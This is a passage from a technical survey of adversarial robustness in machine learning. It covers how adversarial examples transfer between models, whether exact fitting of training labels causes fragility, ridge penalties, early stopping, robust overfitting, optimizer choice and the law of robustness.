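| Same training images, different layer sizes | 6% and 26% | 96% and 98% |
| Different training images | 5% to 8% | 22% to 50% |
| Any of the three, with random noise instead | 2% to 3% | about 3% |

Few of the smallest changes transferred, partly because they stop just beyond one network's decision boundary and another network's boundary is in a slightly different place. When the changes were enlarged, nearly all of them transferred between networks trained on the same images. Between networks trained on different images, a quarter to a half did, a far higher rate than for random noise. This suggests that the fragility depends only partly on the training sample.

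Larger perturbations transfer even better. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained models on five separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images and changed pixel values by 0.3. At least 49% of the adversarial examples made for one neural network fooled each of the others, and for logistic regression, a linear classifier, more than 94% did. Adversarial examples transferred less often between two SVMs, two decision trees or two nearest-neighbour classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier consists of its training sample, so we would expect it to make errors specific to that sample, but Papernot and colleagues suggest instead that transfer is lower because such models have no gradients to attack. On ImageNet, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also found that transfer increased with the size of the perturbation, although its networks were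 all trained on the same data.

Adversarial examples can transfer even between networks that have no classes in common. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) tested this with networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet. The stronger of two attacks altered images to resemble what one network had learned as "train". Six other networks without that class misclassified 60.8% of these images on average and labeled 44.8% of them "large vehicle". When the attack imitated a boat instead, the error rate was still 48.0%, but only 6.3% of the images were classified as large vehicles, so the resemblance transferred best between related classes.

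Strong transfer is evidence against errors that are specific to a sample, but not against a bias that all the learners share. Suppose two linear classifiers have weights $w_1=u+r_1$ and $w_2=u+r_2$. Both learned the part $u$, while $r_1$ and $r_2$ come from their separate samples. If these three parts are at right angles and the two weight vectors are equally long, moving an input one unit against $w_1$ lowers the first score by $\|w_1\|$ and the second by

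$$w_2\cdot\frac{w_1}{\|w_1\|}=\frac{\|u\|^2}{\|w_1\|}=\rho\,\|w_1\|,\qquad \rho=\frac{\|u\|^2}{\|w_1\|^2}.$$

The perturbation must therefore be $1/\rho$ times as long to fool the second classifier. Without a shared part, it never transfers. Szegedy and colleagues made their perturbations about 1.7 times as long, which would be enough if $\rho$ were above 0.6. Since at most half of the enlarged perturbations transferred, a typical $\rho$ would be slightly below 0.6. This is only a rough estimate because their networks weren't linear.

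The shared part $u$ could have several origins. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks behave too linearly, and offered this as the first explanation of why adversarial examples transfer across architectures and training sets. A figure in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different MNIST images of 3s and 7s, and so have similar adversarial examples. The similar weights could reflect real but fragile patterns in the digits, as in the features account, or a shared bias toward one kind of solution.

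The theory of gradient descent on clustered data predicts such a preference. In the setting Frei and colleagues study, the harmful direction depends on the cluster centres, which stay the same when the sample changes. This version of the estimation-centric explanation, unlike the wave model's version, is compatible with strong transfer.

### Learners that do not fit a fixed sample exactly

If a learner that never interpolates is just as fragile, interpolation can't be necessary for adversarial examples. The early MNIST experiments include such a case. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average change per pixel needed to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to zero.

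| Model | Training error | Test error | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two layers of 100 neurons | 0% | 1.6% | 0.058 |
| Network, two layers of 200 neurons | 0% | 1.5% | 0.065 |

The first linear classifier got one in fifteen training images wrong, yet it was as easy to fool as the networks that got every training image right. Classifiers with stronger weight decay were harder to fool but much less accurate. The comparison can't separate the effect of a looser fit from the effect of smaller weights.

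Gilmer and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training their ReLU network, which had about 1.5 million weights, on new examples at every step. Its average loss on new data fell below $10^{-9}$, so it hadn't overfitted, but the average distance to the nearest error soon stopped increasing. The network did in effect fit all its examples, as any accurate classifier does when no labels are wrong, but it lacked the surplus of parameters over examples that produces aliases in the wave model.

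They also trained 60 networks of three architectures on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the nearest error was almost as far away as that rate allows, regardless of the size of the training set. Training repeatedly on a small sample made networks less accurate, but no more fragile than their error rate implied. Dimension did matter, because with fewer than 100 dimensions the attack eventually found no errors in the ReLU network. The wave model, by contrast, is fragile even in one dimension.

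Large models that see most of their data once would be a more realistic test. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs and is still extremely fragile, with an average accuracy of 0.09% when the attacker may change pixel values by 4/255. But it isn't a one-pass model, because its training went through those pairs many times. It's also unclear what an exact fit would mean for CLIP, because it learned to match images with captions and Xing and colleagues tested it on classification tasks it hadn't trained for.

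In the same experiments, Xing and colleagues trained CLIP further on labelled, unaltered images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Its clean accuracy on that data set rose from 57.6% to 77.1%, and its accuracy under the 1/255 attack rose slightly, from 0.2% to 2.2%. Fitting the labels more closely therefore didn't make CLIP more fragile, although it had almost no robustness left to lose. The fragility isn't inherent in matching images with text either. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that versions of CLIP with robust image and text encoders stay much more accurate under attack but lose some clean accuracy.

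No published experiment seems to compare two image-text models that differ only in whether training repeated the data. The same comparison is missing for language models, which often see most of their training text about once. Attacks on language models succeed, but without that comparison we can't tell whether repeating the data or fitting it closely makes a difference. The evidence that interpolation isn't necessary for adversarial examples therefore comes from small models and synthetic data, where it is fairly clear.

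### An interpolating rule that resists small changes

Conversely, interpolation does not necessarily make a classifier fragile. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, fits every training label exactly, yet Hagai and Weiss (2024) prove in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* that it can be robust.

Suppose a test input is at distance $d$ from the nearest training example of its own class and more than $d+\delta$ from the nearest one of any other class. A change to the input shorter than $\delta/2$ alters each of these distances by less than $\delta/2$, so the nearest-neighbor rule's prediction stays the same. If the classes are at least $d_0$ apart everywhere, the rule therefore withstands changes of up to $d_0/2$ on every training input. As the number of training examples grows without limit, the same becomes true of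 test inputs, because each one eventually has a training example of its own class very close to it.

The assumption that classes are separate excludes wrong labels scattered among right ones. Hagai and Weiss cite earlier work that found the rule's robust accuracy approaches zero when classes overlap. Belkin and colleagues proved a similar result for interpolation with label noise.

They compared the rule with ResNet18 networks on 135 two-class tasks, such as dog against frog. Each task used a pair of classes from CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The first adversary could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on the other two datasets. The second could make any change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on the other two. They used TRADES to train against the first adversary, choosing settings separately for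 each task. The table shows average accuracy on test images.

| Tasks | Classifier | No attack | Limit per pixel value | Limit on total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| | Ordinary network | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| | TRADES | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 97.4% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| | Ordinary network | 98.8% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
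| | TRADES | 97.0% | 79.1% | 2.1% |
| MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 99.6% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| | Ordinary network | 99.9% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| | TRADES | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% |

Nearest neighbour did better than the ordinary networks under both adversaries on all three datasets. It did worse than TRADES under the adversary used in TRADES training, but better under the other. Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and nearest neighbour did better than almost all of them when the limit was on the total length of the perturbation.

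The second kind of perturbation is much more powerful than the first, although Hagai and Weiss describe it as only slightly different. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, so an adversary allowed that length can do everything the first one can. It can also put the whole change into one pixel, turning it from black to white. On MNIST, a perturbation of length 8.4 can turn 70 white pixels black, which could erase much of a digit.

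Some of the figures are also doubtful. Because the second adversary is strictly stronger, accuracy in the last column can't be higher than in the column before it. For nearest neighbour on MNIST it is 6 points higher, so at least one of those averages must be wrong. The ordinary networks' accuracy of 86% on clean CIFAR-10 images is low for tasks with only two classes. It is also lower than the accuracy of networks trained with TRADES, which usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so the ordinary networks may not be a fair sample of ordinary training.

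The Fashion-MNIST tasks give the best comparison because the two kinds of classifier have almost the same clean accuracy on them. Nearest neighbour fits the training labels exactly and still classifies 72.7% of test images correctly under the per-pixel limit, while the ordinary networks classify 5.6% correctly. Interpolation alone therefore does not cause fragility when labels are clean and classes are separate. The wave model led to the same conclusion.

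On harder data, the rule's weakness is accuracy. Hagai and Weiss don't recommend it for classifying images by their pixels, and the guarantee for test inputs may require an impossible amount of data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* points out that it fails on the concentric spheres, although they are clearly separate. A point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.64 from a point on the inner sphere, and farther than that from other points on its own sphere. Nearest neighbour therefore assigns nearly every new point to the inner sphere and is wrong about half of them, even without an adversary.

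## Stopping short of an exact fit

If fitting every training label makes a learner fragile, the most direct remedy is to stop before the fit is exact. A ridge penalty does this by charging the learner for large coefficients. For a linear rule with coefficients $\theta$, the learner minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\theta\cdot x_i\big)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a looser fit. Early stopping leaves the training error as it is and ends gradient descent before that error reaches zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, which is also where gradient descent from zero ends up if nobody stops it.

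In linear models the two methods act alike, because both fit strong patterns in the data before weak ones. Take a principal direction of the training inputs, and let $s$ be the mean square of the inputs along it. The ridge solution keeps a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the exact fit's coefficient in that direction. Gradient descent keeps about $1-e^{-st}$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $t=10$, the shares are:

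| Mean square along the direction | Ridge penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 10% |

### Shrinking a noiseless fit

A ridge penalty is usually used to handle noise, but it can also help when every label is correct. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) prove this for linear regression in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, and its label is $\theta^*\cdot x$, where $\theta^*$ has length 1 and $d$ is larger than the number of training examples. The adversary may move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$, but not along $\theta^*$, because that would change the right answer. The true rule therefore has an adversarial risk of zero, and all the risk of a learned rule comes from estimation error.

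A learned rule $\hat\theta$ can go wrong in two ways. It can fall short of $\theta^*$ along the true direction, by an amount $a$, and it can have a component of length $b$ at right angles to it. On a random input, its prediction is off by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The adversary can then push the prediction a further $\varepsilon b$ away from the truth. Averaging the squared error gives the formula that Donhauser and colleagues derive:

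$$R_\varepsilon=a^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\;b\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

Without an adversary, $a$ and $b$ count equally, but under attack $b$ counts for more, so accepting a larger $a$ to get a smaller $b$ can be worthwhile.

Suppose there are twice as many dimensions as examples and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. The minimum-norm fit is the projection of $\theta^*$ onto the subspace that the training inputs span, which has half the dimensions, so $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5.

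| Fit | $a$ | $b$ | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| The same, multiplied by 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Ridge with $\lambda=0.2$ | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Shrinking the fit by a small fraction $u$ raises the clean risk by only $u^2/2$, but it shortens $b$ in proportion to $u$, which helps under attack. The ridge penalty in the table is close to the best one, yet multiplying the fit by 0.8 does slightly better. Ridge shrinks the weaker directions of the sample more than the stronger ones, which does not help here because $\theta^*$ is no more likely to lie along one direction than another.

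The gain is at most about 5% of the adversarial risk, because shrinkage cannot recover the half of the dimensions that the data never covered. With six dimensions per example, the same formula gives the minimum-norm fit an adversarial risk of 1.07, worse than always predicting zero. Donhauser and colleagues find that the best penalty grows with the number of dimensions per example. Clean risk, however, is lowest with no penalty in this noiseless problem.

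Multiplying a classifier's whole fit by 0.8 changes none of its predictions, because only the sign of the output counts. In the wave model of Narang and colleagues, stopping training early only scales the fit in this way. All the labels are +1 and the training points form an even grid, so each step of gradient descent raises the fit by the same amount at every training point. At any moment during training, the fit is a scaled-down copy of the final one. Halfway through, when it equals 0.5 at the training points instead of 1, its dips are half as deep but still negative. The predicted labels, and therefore the clean and adversarial errors, are the same as for the exact fit. A ridge penalty on the weighted norm has the same effect, so avoiding interpolation doesn't help in this model.

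### Noise hidden in weak directions

Early stopping and ridge penalties can help far more when the labels are noisy. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study linear regression with noisy labels, under conditions where the minimum-norm interpolator's clean risk goes to zero as the data grows. They prove that, unless the noise is very small, the interpolator's adversarial risk grows without limit at any fixed perturbation radius, even though the true rule stays robust.

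The reason is the size of the coefficients $\hat\theta$. An adversary who can move the input by $\varepsilon$ in any direction can shift a linear prediction by $\varepsilon\|\hat\theta\|$, so the adversarial risk is at least $\varepsilon^2\|\hat\theta\|^2$. Hao and Zhang show that $\|\hat\theta\|^2$ is at least of order $n\sigma^2/V$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $V$ is the total variance of the inputs across all the weak directions.

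For example, suppose the true output is the first input coordinate, which has variance 1, and the labels contain noise of variance 1. Another $D$ coordinates are irrelevant, and each has variance $1/D$. To fit $n$ noisy labels exactly, the learner has to use the irrelevant coordinates, and the vector of their coefficients has a squared length of about $n$. On a new input, the contributions of these coordinates mostly cancel, adding only about $n/D$ to the clean risk. An adversary can align a perturbation with the coefficients so that the contributions add up. The table gives approximate risks for a perturbation radius of 0.1, with $\lambda=0.1$ for ridge and $t=10$ for early stopping.

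| Examples | Irrelevant coordinates | Method | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | Exact fit | 0.020 | 1.2 |
| | | Ridge penalty | 0.018 | 0.06 |
| | | Early stopping | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Exact fit | 0.002 | 10 |
| | | Ridge penalty | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| | | Early stopping | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The exact fit is very accurate on clean inputs, but under attack it is worse than always predicting zero, which would have a risk of 1. Both remedies work because the signal lies in a strong direction and the fitted noise lies in weak ones. With 100 examples, the inputs have a mean square of 1 along the strong direction and 0.01 along the weak ones, so the ridge penalty keeps 91% of the signal and 9% of the noise.

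Real data may not separate so neatly. Hao and Zhang prove another theorem for data in which both the variance of the inputs and the importance of each direction decline slowly, so that no cut-off divides signal from noise. With any ridge penalty, either the adversarial risk still grows without bound or the clean risk becomes arbitrarily many times larger than that of the exact fit. They conclude in their abstract that the two risks cannot both be small. The theorem is weaker than that, because the clean risk of the exact fit is itself shrinking to zero, and a risk many times larger can still be small. In the table, the ridge penalty makes the clean risk with 1,000 examples more than four times that of the exact fit, but it is still only 0.009.

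Hao and Zhang attribute the fragility to noise alone. Without noise, they argue, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true coefficients and so is always robust. Donhauser and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they measure robustness differently. In the noiseless example above, the minimum-norm fit has length 0.71 and the true rule has length 1, so the fit is less sensitive overall. However, half of the fit's squared length comes from directions that should have no effect, and these are the directions that Donhauser and colleagues' adversary uses.

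Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that a linear classifier trained on perturbed inputs can fit noisy labels and still have near-optimal clean and adversarial risks, provided the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang regard this theorem as consistent with their own result because the theorem requires a low noise level.

### Early stopping in a small network

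Hao and Zhang extend their first theorem to very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, where the network is nearly linear in its weights. For networks whose weights move further, the evidence comes from experiments. Peng and Yang report one in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, the paper whose minimax theory quantifies how much interpolating noisy labels harms robustness. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict fuel consumption from weight and horsepower, using Auto MPG, a data set of 392 cars. They trained on 300 cars and tested on the other 92, repeating the split 100 times. Inputs ranged from 0 to 1, and the adversary could change each by up to 0.1.

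| Passes through the training data | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.595 | 1.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.681 | 3.042 |

The extra training raised the median clean risk by 14% and more than doubled the median adversarial risk. Adversarial risk was lowest after 20 passes and clean risk after 30, so stopping at the lowest clean risk would have meant training slightly too long for robustness. The figures after 1,000 passes are uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.25 for clean risk and 1.2 for adversarial risk. Even at 30 passes, the adversarial risk was more than twice the clean risk. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a car that really had a different weight would use a different amount of fuel.

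### Robust overfitting

Early stopping has its largest measured effect on networks that already train on perturbed inputs. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off as a network fits its data more closely. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a different pattern in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the test error under attack fell sharply when they first reduced the learning rate, after 100 passes through the data, then rose for the rest of training while the error on the perturbed training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. The table shows the error under PGD attacks that could change each colour value by up to the radius. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

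| Data set | Radius | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping training at the right time reduced error as much as several years of better algorithms had. TRADES had reported an error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers took as a clear advance over plain adversarial training. That figure depended on stopping early, and when Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error was 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, stopped early and tested with the same attack, reached 42.3%. These comparisons used the test set to choose the stopping point, which could have made early stopping look too good. But when Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point for a smaller network using 1,000 held-out training images,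 the error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best possible stopping point.

Other standard remedies for overfitting helped less than early stopping. On the same smaller network, hiding a random patch of each training image gave a final error of 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. The best penalty on squared weights, the network counterpart of ridge, gave 55.2%. Penalties and early stopping are nearly equivalent in linear models, but evidently not in deep networks. Excess capacity doesn't explain the effect, because wider networks had lower errors both at their best point in training and at the end. Only adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by another network, and then stopping early clearly improved on early stopping alone, bringing the error down to 40.2%.

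According to Donhauser and colleagues, much of the later work on causes has focused on noise in the training data and on how smooth the network's decision boundary is. Adversarial training can itself create noise by moving an input across the true boundary but keeping its old label. The researchers tested this possibility with a linear classifier, using logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 8,000 dimensions. The true label depended on a single coordinate. Perturbations of up to 0.1 per coordinate moved about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary. When they allowed only perturbations that could not cross it, the training data contained no noise, but the classifier still overfitted in the same way.

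The harm seems to come after training error has already reached zero. As Donhauser and colleagues weakened the ridge penalty, the classifier eventually labelled every perturbed training example correctly. Weakening the penalty much further substantially raised both the clean and the adversarial error. Without a penalty, training ends at the classifier with the largest margin on its hardest examples. The researchers conjecture that the learner can enlarge that margin only by giving small weights to many irrelevant coordinates, which an adversary can exploit all at once. A penalty gives the average example more influence on the classifier, and the one relevant coordinate is enough to classify that example. The researchers have not proved this explanation, but their simulations agree with it.

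When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough training labels, the unpenalized classifier became more robust, which seems at odds with the earlier experiments on label noise. The classifier could no longer fit every training label, so it never reached the fragile maximum-margin solution. The researchers don't recommend flipping labels as a defence, since the best ridge penalty gave a lower adversarial risk at every noise level they tried.

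### Early stopping without adversarial training

Robust overfitting is the loss of robustness that a network gained from adversarial training. An ordinarily trained network has much less robustness to lose. Donhauser and colleagues found that the penalty didn't help when they used ordinary training on the same logistic regression problem. Whenever there were more dimensions than examples, the adversarial risk was as high as it could be, with or without it.

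Donhauser and colleagues also used ordinary training to teach networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 1s from 3s. To remove possible noise, they first trained three networks on MNIST and discarded every image that any of the three took more than 100 passes to fit. Robust accuracy was still higher at the best point in training than at the end. But in their plot, stopping at that point gained at most about 5 percentage points for networks with up to 10,000 hidden units, with or without the cleaning.

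This is a far easier task than CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network classifies no images correctly when attacked at 8/255. If early stopping gained 5 points there too, 95% of images would still be vulnerable. Rice and colleagues trained all their networks on perturbed images, so their results don't show how much early stopping helps an ordinary network. Earlier experiments give little reason to expect a larger gain. The linear classifier of Szegedy and colleagues and the network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on fresh data were both fragile, though neither fit a fixed training set exactly. Early stopping did help in the two-digit experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, but they had deliberately flipped some of the labels.

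### Removing suspect labels

Another way to avoid fitting wrong labels is to remove the mislabeled examples and then fit the rest as closely as one likes. Researchers usually find these examples by looking for ones that networks are slow to learn. Donhauser and colleagues cleaned MNIST this way. They cite work arguing that such cleaning can largely prevent robust overfitting, but in their own results a gap remained between the best and final robust accuracy.

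A milder version keeps suspect examples but gives their errors less weight in training. In an overparameterized linear model trained to an exact fit, this doesn't change the final model, because gradient descent from zero still ends at the minimum-norm fit. The weights affect only how fast it gets there. Down-weighting therefore has to be combined with a penalty or early stopping. In the case with 100 examples and 10,000 irrelevant coordinates, a learner with a ridge penalty of 0.1 fits about 9% of the noise in an ordinary label, but only about 1% if the example has a tenth of the normal weight.

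Filtering out wrong labels has to be very thorough to protect a learner that fits every remaining label. In the ten-cluster example based on the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, about 53 wrong labels were enough to make every input vulnerable, however large the training set. If 1% of 50,000 labels are wrong and a filter removes 90% of them, 50 remain, which is close to the number in that example.

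A stricter filter removes more correct examples. Networks are slow to learn both mislabelled images and rare but correctly labelled ones, so a filter based on learning speed can't separate the two. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images has 500 wrong labels and 1,000 rare but correctly labelled images, and the filter discards all 1,500. The classifier may then fail on the 2% of test images that are rare in the same ways. The robust networks of Sanyal and colleagues had a similar weakness.

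For standard image data, the benefit is unlikely to outweigh this drawback, since even the less accurate human labels that Paleka and Sanyal used for CIFAR-10 barely affected robustness.

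## Changing which solution the learner prefers

A looser fit didn't help in the wave model because it only scaled the learned function. Other remedies change the function's shape, so the learner may still fit every training label exactly, but with a different function.

In the wave model, the simplest such change is to give the true feature, the constant, more weight, which Narang and colleagues compare to turning a knob. In the fragile example with 100 training points, the constant has ten times the weight of a wave. Raising this to about 22 times lifts the deepest dips above zero, and the classifier then makes no errors, with or without an adversary. The learner still fits the training data exactly and minimizes a weighted norm.

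The extra weight, however, has to go to the right feature. Suppose the learner gives the wave $\cos(100\pi x)$ 1,000 times the weight of every other feature, including the constant. This wave equals 1 at every training point, so the learner again fits the training data exactly. But the wave now makes up about 95% of the fitted function, and the classifier is wrong on roughly half of all inputs.

Held-out examples would expose that mistake, but their labels are a poor guide to how much weight the right feature needs, because the clean error in the fragile example is already low and can't improve much. The squared error on held-out inputs is more informative because it falls a lot as the constant gains weight. Someone still has to supply the candidate features, though. If the labels alternate like a sine wave, the extra weight has to go to that wave instead, and for photographs nobody can write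 down the robust feature.

### Norms and the perturbations they protect against

A learner that doesn't know the true feature can still choose which norm to minimize. For a linear classifier with coefficients $w$, this choice determines which perturbations the classifier resists. An adversary who can add any change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ can lower the score $w\cdot x$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where

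$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

is called the dual norm. If the limit applies to each number separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the adversary moves every number by $\varepsilon$, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients. If the limit applies to the total of all the changes (the $\ell_1$ norm), the adversary spends everything on the number with the largest coefficient, and the dual norm is the size of that coefficient. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

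*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses an older result about these norms. Among all linear rules with a score of at least 1 on every positive training example and at most −1 on every negative one, the rule with the smallest dual norm withstands the largest perturbations of the training inputs.

For example, suppose the input (2, 1) has the label +1 and the input (−2, −1) has the label −1. The table shows three rules that fit both labels exactly, the training method that leads to each, and the size of the change that brings the score to zero.

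| Coefficients | Training method | Limit per number | Limit on Euclidean length | Limit on total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | Coordinate descent | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | Gradient descent | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| (0.33, 0.33) | Sign gradient descent | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

Each rule is the most robust of the three against one kind of adversary. The training methods differ in how they turn a gradient into a step. Gradient descent changes every coefficient in proportion to its gradient, so here it changes the first twice as much as the second. Coordinate descent changes only the coefficient with the largest gradient, while sign gradient descent changes all coefficients by the same amount. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that if a linear rule can separate the data, each of these methods converges to the rule with the largest margin in its own norm, wherever it starts.

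The differences can be much larger in high dimensions. In the earlier calculation with 99 numbers, gradient descent learned a rule that a change fifty times smaller could fool. Coordinate descent would have learned the true rule from the same example, because the relevant number was the largest. If one of the irrelevant numbers had been 3, coordinate descent would have put all the weight on that number instead. Choosing a norm therefore also requires a guess about the true function, though a less specific one than choosing a feature does.

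Faghri and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic data with more dimensions than examples. For each kind of attack, the matching optimizer found the most robust classifier, and so did a very small explicit penalty on the matching norm. The gaps between methods grew with the ratio of dimensions to examples. These guarantees apply to perturbed training inputs and don't cover accuracy on new inputs.

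Architecture can also change which norm training minimizes. When gradient descent trains a two-layer linear convolutional network, it minimizes the sum of the sizes of the classifier's Fourier coefficients, which are the strengths of the waves that make up the classifier. The result is the classifier most robust to perturbations in which the strength of each wave is limited. Faghri and colleagues used perturbations of this kind to attack defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. All of the networks had almost zero accuracy when each wave could have a strength of up to 20/255, so their robustness did not carry over well to this kind of perturbation.

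### SGD and adaptive optimizers

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, or by an adaptive method such as Adam or RMSProp. Adaptive methods rescale the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. If they keep no memory of earlier steps, they reduce to sign gradient descent.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven data sets. They tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the models with the best validation accuracy. The three methods had similar accuracy on clean data, but SGD gave the most robust network on every data set, both under random noise and under adversarial attacks that limited either the Euclidean size of the perturbation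 or the change to each pixel.

They attribute the difference to parts of the input that the task doesn't need. When they removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, accuracy on the original test images barely changed. They then added noise to test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally, but noise in higher bands did more damage to networks trained with Adam or RMSProp.

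The two-number example shows how an optimizer can cause this. All the training inputs lie along the direction (2, 1), and the coefficients from gradient descent point the same way. The coefficients from sign gradient descent also have a component at right angles to the data, which has no effect on clean inputs but which an adversary can exploit. Ma and colleagues prove for squared error that a linear rule with zero clean risk has an adversarial risk of $\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2/2$ at a Euclidean radius of $\varepsilon$, so among such rules, the one with the smallest coefficients is the most robust. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) constructs a learning problem in which the solution from SGD is more robust than the adaptive one under both the Euclidean and the per-number limit.

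Using SGD avoids some additional fragility, but Ma and colleagues don't propose it as a defence. In the theorems on clustered data, plain gradient descent still reaches fragile ReLU networks. Small coefficients limit how fast a linear model's output can change as the input moves, but small parameters give a much weaker guarantee in a network with several layers, so researchers also study the rate of change directly.

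### How steep an exact fit must be

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. A linear rule's Lipschitz constant is the length of its coefficient vector. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy labels with a small Lipschitz constant. For $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters, the law is roughly

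$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Formally, for some constant $c$,

$$\Pr\big[|f(X)-\mathbb E f(X)|\ge t\big]\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition. A mixture of several such distributions may not, but the theorem covers mixtures too, as long as they have few components compared with the number of examples. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to other data. With purely random labels of +1 and −1, and leaving out constants, the argument goes as follows:

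1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data. Its average output is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1, so the chance that it outputs that label at a random input is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. About half of the $n$ examples have that label. The chance that the function fits all of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. In a class of $N$ such functions, the chance that any of them fits the data is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $\ln N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.
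4. A model with $p$ adjustable parameters contains infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter slightly hardly changes the output. After rounding, $\ln N$ is about $p$, apart from logarithmic factors. An exact fit therefore needs $p\ge nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law.

Real labels are only partly random. The full theorem covers any function whose average squared training error is below the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by $\epsilon$, because such a function must have fitted part of the noise. The bound has an extra factor of $\epsilon/\sigma$. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law does not apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level.

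### What the law implies for model size

By the classical rule of thumb, a model needs about as many parameters as examples to fit its data. To keep the Lipschitz constant at a fixed level, the law requires about $d$ times as many. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples with 3,072 dimensions each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Bubeck and Sellke expect the effective dimension of images to be much lower than the number of pixels, which would reduce the requirement.

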